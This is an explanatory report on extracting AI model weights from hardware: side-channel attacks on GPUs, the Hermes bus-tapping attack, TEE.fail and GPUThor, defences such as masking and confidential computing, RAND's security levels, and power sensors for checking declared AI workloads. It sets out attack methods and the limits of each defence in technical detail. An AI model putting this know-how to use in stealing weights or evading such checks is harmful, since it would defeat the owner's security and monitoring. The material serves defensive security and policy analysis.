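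One cause is rounding. These networks used 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant decimal digits. With exactly three digits, adding either 1.23 or 1.24 to 456 gives 457, so an attacker cannot tell from the result which was added. The running sums that separate 3 from 6 therefore create new ties between weights close in value, and these ties become more common as the sum grows. The closest wrong candidate gave the same result as the correct weight for about a quarter of inputs at the first weight in a sum, about half at the second, and nearly all late in a long sum.

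Deeper layers also receive less varied data, because a classifier gradually discards differences between pictures that don't matter for its answer, and ReLU turns many values into zero. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never affects the signal and CPA cannot recover it. Such weights don't affect the answers either, which is one reason functional copies are much easier to make. Real photographs worked better than random inputs because they kept the data more varied in the later layers. Qaiss and colleagues also criticise the use of random weights in earlier tests, including BarraCUDA's. In their simulation, random weights drawn from BarraCUDA's range produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer, so the deeper layers of such a network are a poor guide to those of a trained one.

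Errors also carry forward, because the attacker has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far. Many small errors disappear through rounding, or when ReLU turns both the right and the wrong value into zero, but convolutions and pooling tend to spread them. Some large errors occur when all of a filter's inputs are zero or positive, because flipping the sign of every weight then leaves the signal almost unchanged. In the final layer of the small classifier, a sign error like this made the copy consistently wrong about one kind of picture. A few labelled examples were enough to find and fix the mistake.

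Noise makes all of this much worse. When the noise had a standard deviation equivalent to 16 bit flips, 800,000 traces did not produce a functional copy of the small network. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements at about 850 bit flips by raising the noise in their simulation until its results matched BarraCUDA's. That simulation used random weights and supplied the correct earlier values at each step, and the attack recovered about 86 percent of the first layer of EfficientNet-B0. With a trained network, realistic inputs and errors carried forward, it recovered 33.9 percent of the first layer and under 2 percent of the second, from 12.24 million traces.

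That experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. The noise figure is also an estimate for one attack. The simulation used one filter position per weight, whereas *Kraken* combined several uses of the same weight, so a better attack might need fewer traces. But *Kraken* recovered only a first layer, with specially chosen inputs, and closing the gap would take an enormous improvement.

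### What a thief can do with part of a model

An attacker does not need to recover every layer. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that their noise-free attack had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The partial copies were also better for designing images that fool the original. The attacker can tell where to stop because, once recovery starts to fail, the best guess no longer stands out clearly from the others.

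Adapted versions of public language models may be easier targets, since only the changes are secret. A common way of adapting them, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Horvath and colleagues suggest that this makes attacks with a nearby probe more realistic. But their Llama experiment targeted the model's original weights, and nobody has yet shown such an attack on LoRA weights.

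Qaiss and colleagues did not simulate transformers, but they consider their techniques unlikely to scale to them, since GPT-3 has 96 layers and a noise-free attack already failed on ResNet-18, which has 21. That is reasonable, though transformers process data differently from image classifiers, so the exponential growth may not carry over exactly. They also left integer arithmetic for later work. Integers add without rounding, so using them would remove one of the main obstacles, and in BarraCUDA, recovering 8-bit weights took far fewer traces than recovering 16-bit ones.

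### Masking, shuffling and shielding

Masking combines the secret values with fresh random numbers in every run, so the signal no longer depends on the weight alone. In a simple version, the chip splits the weight 3 into 10 and −7 in one run and into −4 and 7 in the next. It multiplies each part by the input and adds the results only late in the calculation, which gives the same answer as using the original weight. An attacker who tests candidate weights against either part sees only random variation. This example doubles the number of multiplications, and the chip also needs a good source of random numbers. Activation functions are harder to mask, because applying ReLU to each part separately would give the wrong answer.

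Shuffling randomizes the order of a layer's multiplications in every run. CPA compares the same moment across thousands of traces, but with shuffling that moment corresponds to a different weight each time. This weakens the signal but does not remove it, so an attacker with enough traces may still succeed. *CSI NN* warns that masking could slow a network down substantially and that good random number generators are expensive, but gives no measurements. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* also recommend both methods without measuring their overhead.

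Horvath and colleagues suggest a change with less overhead for 16-bit networks. Most neurons add a constant, the bias, at the end of their sum. If the chip starts the sum with the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they tested, which store the bias in a different format.

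A metal enclosure should stop attacks from a distance, and Horvath and colleagues think it would make masking and shuffling unnecessary against them. It does much less against someone who can open the device. Batina and colleagues cut into the chip's package, and Horvath and colleagues removed the cooling block for their BarraCUDA attack. When they reported the attack to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A manufacturer can't easily do that once customers have its cameras or robots.

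## Copying the whole model: the Hermes attack and frontier weight security

Recovering weights from a chip's radiation takes an enormous number of traces, which an attacker can avoid by tapping the PCIe bus. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded the weights and commands on their way to the GPU and rebuilt entire networks from them. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2021.

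The Hermes attack assumes that a supplier licenses its model to a customer who runs it on their own machines, for example in a surveillance system or a self-driving car. A licence can cost a million dollars a year, so someone at the customer's company has a motive to copy the model. The supplier may have encrypted the disk and put the model in a protected area of the processor. But the customer owns the machine and can attach a recording device between the processor and the GPU, where the data travelled unencrypted.

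### From bus traffic to a working copy

The raw recording of the bus traffic is hard to interpret. When a GPU processed a single picture with a small digit recogniser, more than a million packets crossed the bus. Only about 2 percent of them were useful, and many arrived out of order. Nvidia does not publish the format of its GPU commands, so Zhu and colleagues first ran known programs and networks and looked for the patterns they left in the traffic. The useful commands either move data into the GPU's memory or launch a kernel.

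The traffic includes the kernels' code but doesn't label the type of each layer. Different types of layer use different kernels, so the attacker can identify a layer's type by comparing this code with kernels from known networks. Each launch command also contains the addresses where the kernel reads its input and writes its output, so the attacker can connect the layers by matching addresses, as in DeepSniffer.

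The attacker finds the weights by working backwards from the command that launches a kernel. For example, a launch command might give address 500 as the location of a convolution kernel's weights. An earlier command copied the contents of address 200 to address 500, and before that, another moved 2,304 bytes from main memory to address 200, so those bytes are the layer's weights. The attacker can check this against the layer's dimensions, since eight filters of 3 by 3 pixels with eight input channels have 576 weights, which take up 2,304 bytes at four bytes each.

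Zhu and colleagues tested three consumer GPUs, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They copied three networks: the digit recogniser, with about 545,000 weights; a version of VGG-16, with 15 million; and ResNet-20, with 274,000. They needed to record each network processing only one image, and the reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals: 98.25, 93.59 and 91.45 percent. This method reads the actual weights instead of estimating them, although a good functional copy could also match the original's accuracy.

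Hermes is arguably not a side-channel attack. The bus is meant to carry the weights, so reading them from it is wiretapping rather than inference from an unintended effect. Only recovering the architecture involves much inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, also lists wiretaps separately from side channels and gives capturing weights in transit as an example of a wiretap. The distinction matters because encryption can stop a wiretap, but it can't stop a chip from radiating while it computes with the decrypted weights. The success of Hermes also doesn't suggest that attacks using power or radiation would work on large models.

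### A trillion weights on the bus

A PCIe link in a recent server has a nominal speed of 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a trillion one-byte weights would cross it in about 16 seconds. At BarraCUDA's rate for 16-bit weights, one machine would need more than 11 million years to recover a trillion weights.

The attacker has to be recording when the server loads the model, though, because that is mainly when the weights cross the link. After that they normally stay in the GPU's memory, and the link carries commands, inputs and outputs. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the operator would also have to split a trillion-weight model across at least eight of these GPUs, possibly in several servers. Someone who tapped the link to one GPU would get about an eighth of the weights at most.

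The recording device would also need enough storage. Zhu and colleagues used one that could store 4 gigabytes in each direction, which a 64-gigabyte-per-second link would fill in a sixteenth of a second. Even a 500-megabyte version of VGG-16 slightly exceeded its capacity, because so much other data accompanies the weights. They suggested a device with 64 gigabytes of storage or capturing a few layers at a time, but tested neither. A well-funded attacker could probably solve these problems if the link was unencrypted.

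### Encrypting the link

Zhu and colleagues considered encrypting the bus traffic, but ordinary GPUs at the time had no hardware for it. Nvidia has since added encryption to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, as part of confidential computing. The model's owner runs their software in a virtual machine whose memory the server's operator cannot read. Before receiving any weights, the GPU uses a secret key built into the chip to prove that it is genuine and running in protected mode, a step called attestation. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a temporary key to encrypt the weights and commands they exchange, so a Hermes-style recorder would capture only encrypted data.

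An attacker could still measure the size and timing of transfers over an encrypted link to the GPU. Encrypting the link also doesn't hide the GPU's power use, electromagnetic radiation or memory access patterns. Researchers have used the memory access patterns of some activation functions to extract parameters from networks inside SGX, Intel's older system for protecting programs from a machine's operator.

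Confidential computing also relies on a few keys staying secret. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could steal some of these keys from the processor's side of the system. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption Intel and AMD use is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker can therefore tell when a value repeats and gradually build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the originals.

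Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract the keys that processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary machine pass for a protected one. The team ran GPU workloads without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check. If a model's owner relied on that check before sending the weights, a dishonest operator could read them directly. The team did not steal a large model this way, but the attacker only has to extract a short key, however big the model is.

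The equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker must also compromise the server's operating system kernel, which is easy for the server's operator but much harder for an outsider who gets into the building. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

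AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. Confidential computing is meant to keep out an operator who controls the server's software, but the vendors do not promise protection against one who inserts hardware into the server. A company that rents servers therefore still has to trust the provider's staff and physical security.

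In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, a rowhammer attack that changes bits in a GPU's memory and needs no physical access. Nvidia had recommended error correction against earlier rowhammer attacks. It can repair one wrong bit and normally detects two, but TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that GPUThor twice produced three wrong bits at once, which the system "repaired" to the wrong value. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, an ordinary program gained full administrator rights on four workstation cards with error correction switched on.

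Administrator access usually lets an attacker read other programs' memory, so it could plausibly expose the weights of an unprotected model on the same machine. But the reported results are crashes and administrator access, not stolen weights. DeepSteal used rowhammer to read weights from a server's main memory, but recovered them only partially. GPUThor's reported targets were workstation cards, not the data-centre GPUs that run frontier models.

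### Security levels for frontier models

A thief with the weights of a frontier model can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. To learn how to prevent such theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and people from national security agencies. Its report describes 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before.

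| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | A skilled individual with $10,000 and several weeks | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or an insider | Software that limits copying, approval by several people, searches for hidden devices |
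| 4 | 100 specialists with $10 million, a year and state support | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection against the simplest radiation attacks |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with $1 billion, several years and state support | Fully isolated storage, added noise and time delays against side channels |

RAND placed each measure at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents, then adjusted these placements after more consultation. The levels therefore also give a rough ranking of the threats. Stolen passwords and outdated software are a concern from level 1, and insiders from level 3. Specific protection against side channels starts at level 4.

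The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, but their opinions on side channels varied widely. RAND notes that many consider it infeasible to extract a full set of weights this way, because there are too many weights and side channels reveal information too slowly. Later simulations by Qaiss and colleagues support this view.

Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells AI services based on confidential computing, also acknowledges that most security breaches come from phishing, unpatched software or exposed passwords. The known leaks of leading models also had ordinary causes. RAND counted one, arguably two, by 2024: Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

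Side channels may be more useful as one step in a larger attack. An attacker can use one to steal the key that decrypts the weights, then copy the file by other means. A key is tiny compared with a model, so slow leakage is much less of an obstacle. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment.

### Who could reach the hardware

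An employee who can already open the weight files does not need side channels or bus taps. These methods are more useful to people who can touch the hardware but cannot log in, such as a cloud provider's technicians, maintenance contractors, or a customer who hosts the model. Others could get in by deception. RAND describes thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at a London bank and installed devices that recorded employees' keystrokes. A guarded data centre is harder to enter than an office, but an intelligence agency could bribe or threaten someone who works there, or tamper with equipment before delivery.

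Physical access can also bypass some of the strongest measures against ordinary hacking. Frontier models take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the servers makes copying them over the network slow and conspicuous. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and said its measures were mainly aimed at non-state attackers. Limits on outgoing data would not affect a recorder attached to the bus, because it sends nothing over the network.

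RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND calls for it at level 4, against attackers with experience of physical operations. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so guards, inspections and supplier checks have to protect against them. RAND also judged that level 5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

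The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to design knowledge and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A spy would probably find it easier to recruit an employee than to reconstruct a frontier model's design from memory traffic.

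### Using the same signals for inspections

The leakage that worries model owners could also help enforce agreements on AI. If countries agreed to restrict training powerful models, inspectors would need to check that GPUs declared as answering users' questions were not secretly training a new model. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) tested whether a sensor clamped around a GPU's power cable could do this. The operator controls the GPU's software but cannot change the sensor's readings.

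Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a statistical model only to the declared activities, which were running a language model and sitting idle. Anything that looked different counted as suspicious. This check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised it, for instance by alternating it with normal use or lowering the GPU's power limit. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training sessions, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

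Only about half an hour of that declared work involved running the language model, and the GPU was idle for the rest. The model had just 168 million weights, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this particular check. An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The biggest weakness is the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the check completely missed one of the disguised runs, and nothing indicated that it had failed. Inspectors would have to make sure the operator was not secretly training during the recording.

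Measuring the amount of computing is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing an operator could do.

Inspections of this kind conflict with weight security. RAND's level 4 bans devices near the stored weights, and level 5 adds noise to hide the kinds of signals an inspector would want to measure. A slow sensor might detect training without exposing the weights, but Kimpson did not test this. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings per second, and more than 99 percent of the variation during training occurred at frequencies below 20 kilohertz. The attacks that recover weights look for differences between individual additions, and a GPU performs hundreds of millions of these in sequence every second, so a slow sensor could not distinguish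 them. An operator could also use level 5's noise to hide prohibited training, so an agreement would have to specify which signals operators may suppress.
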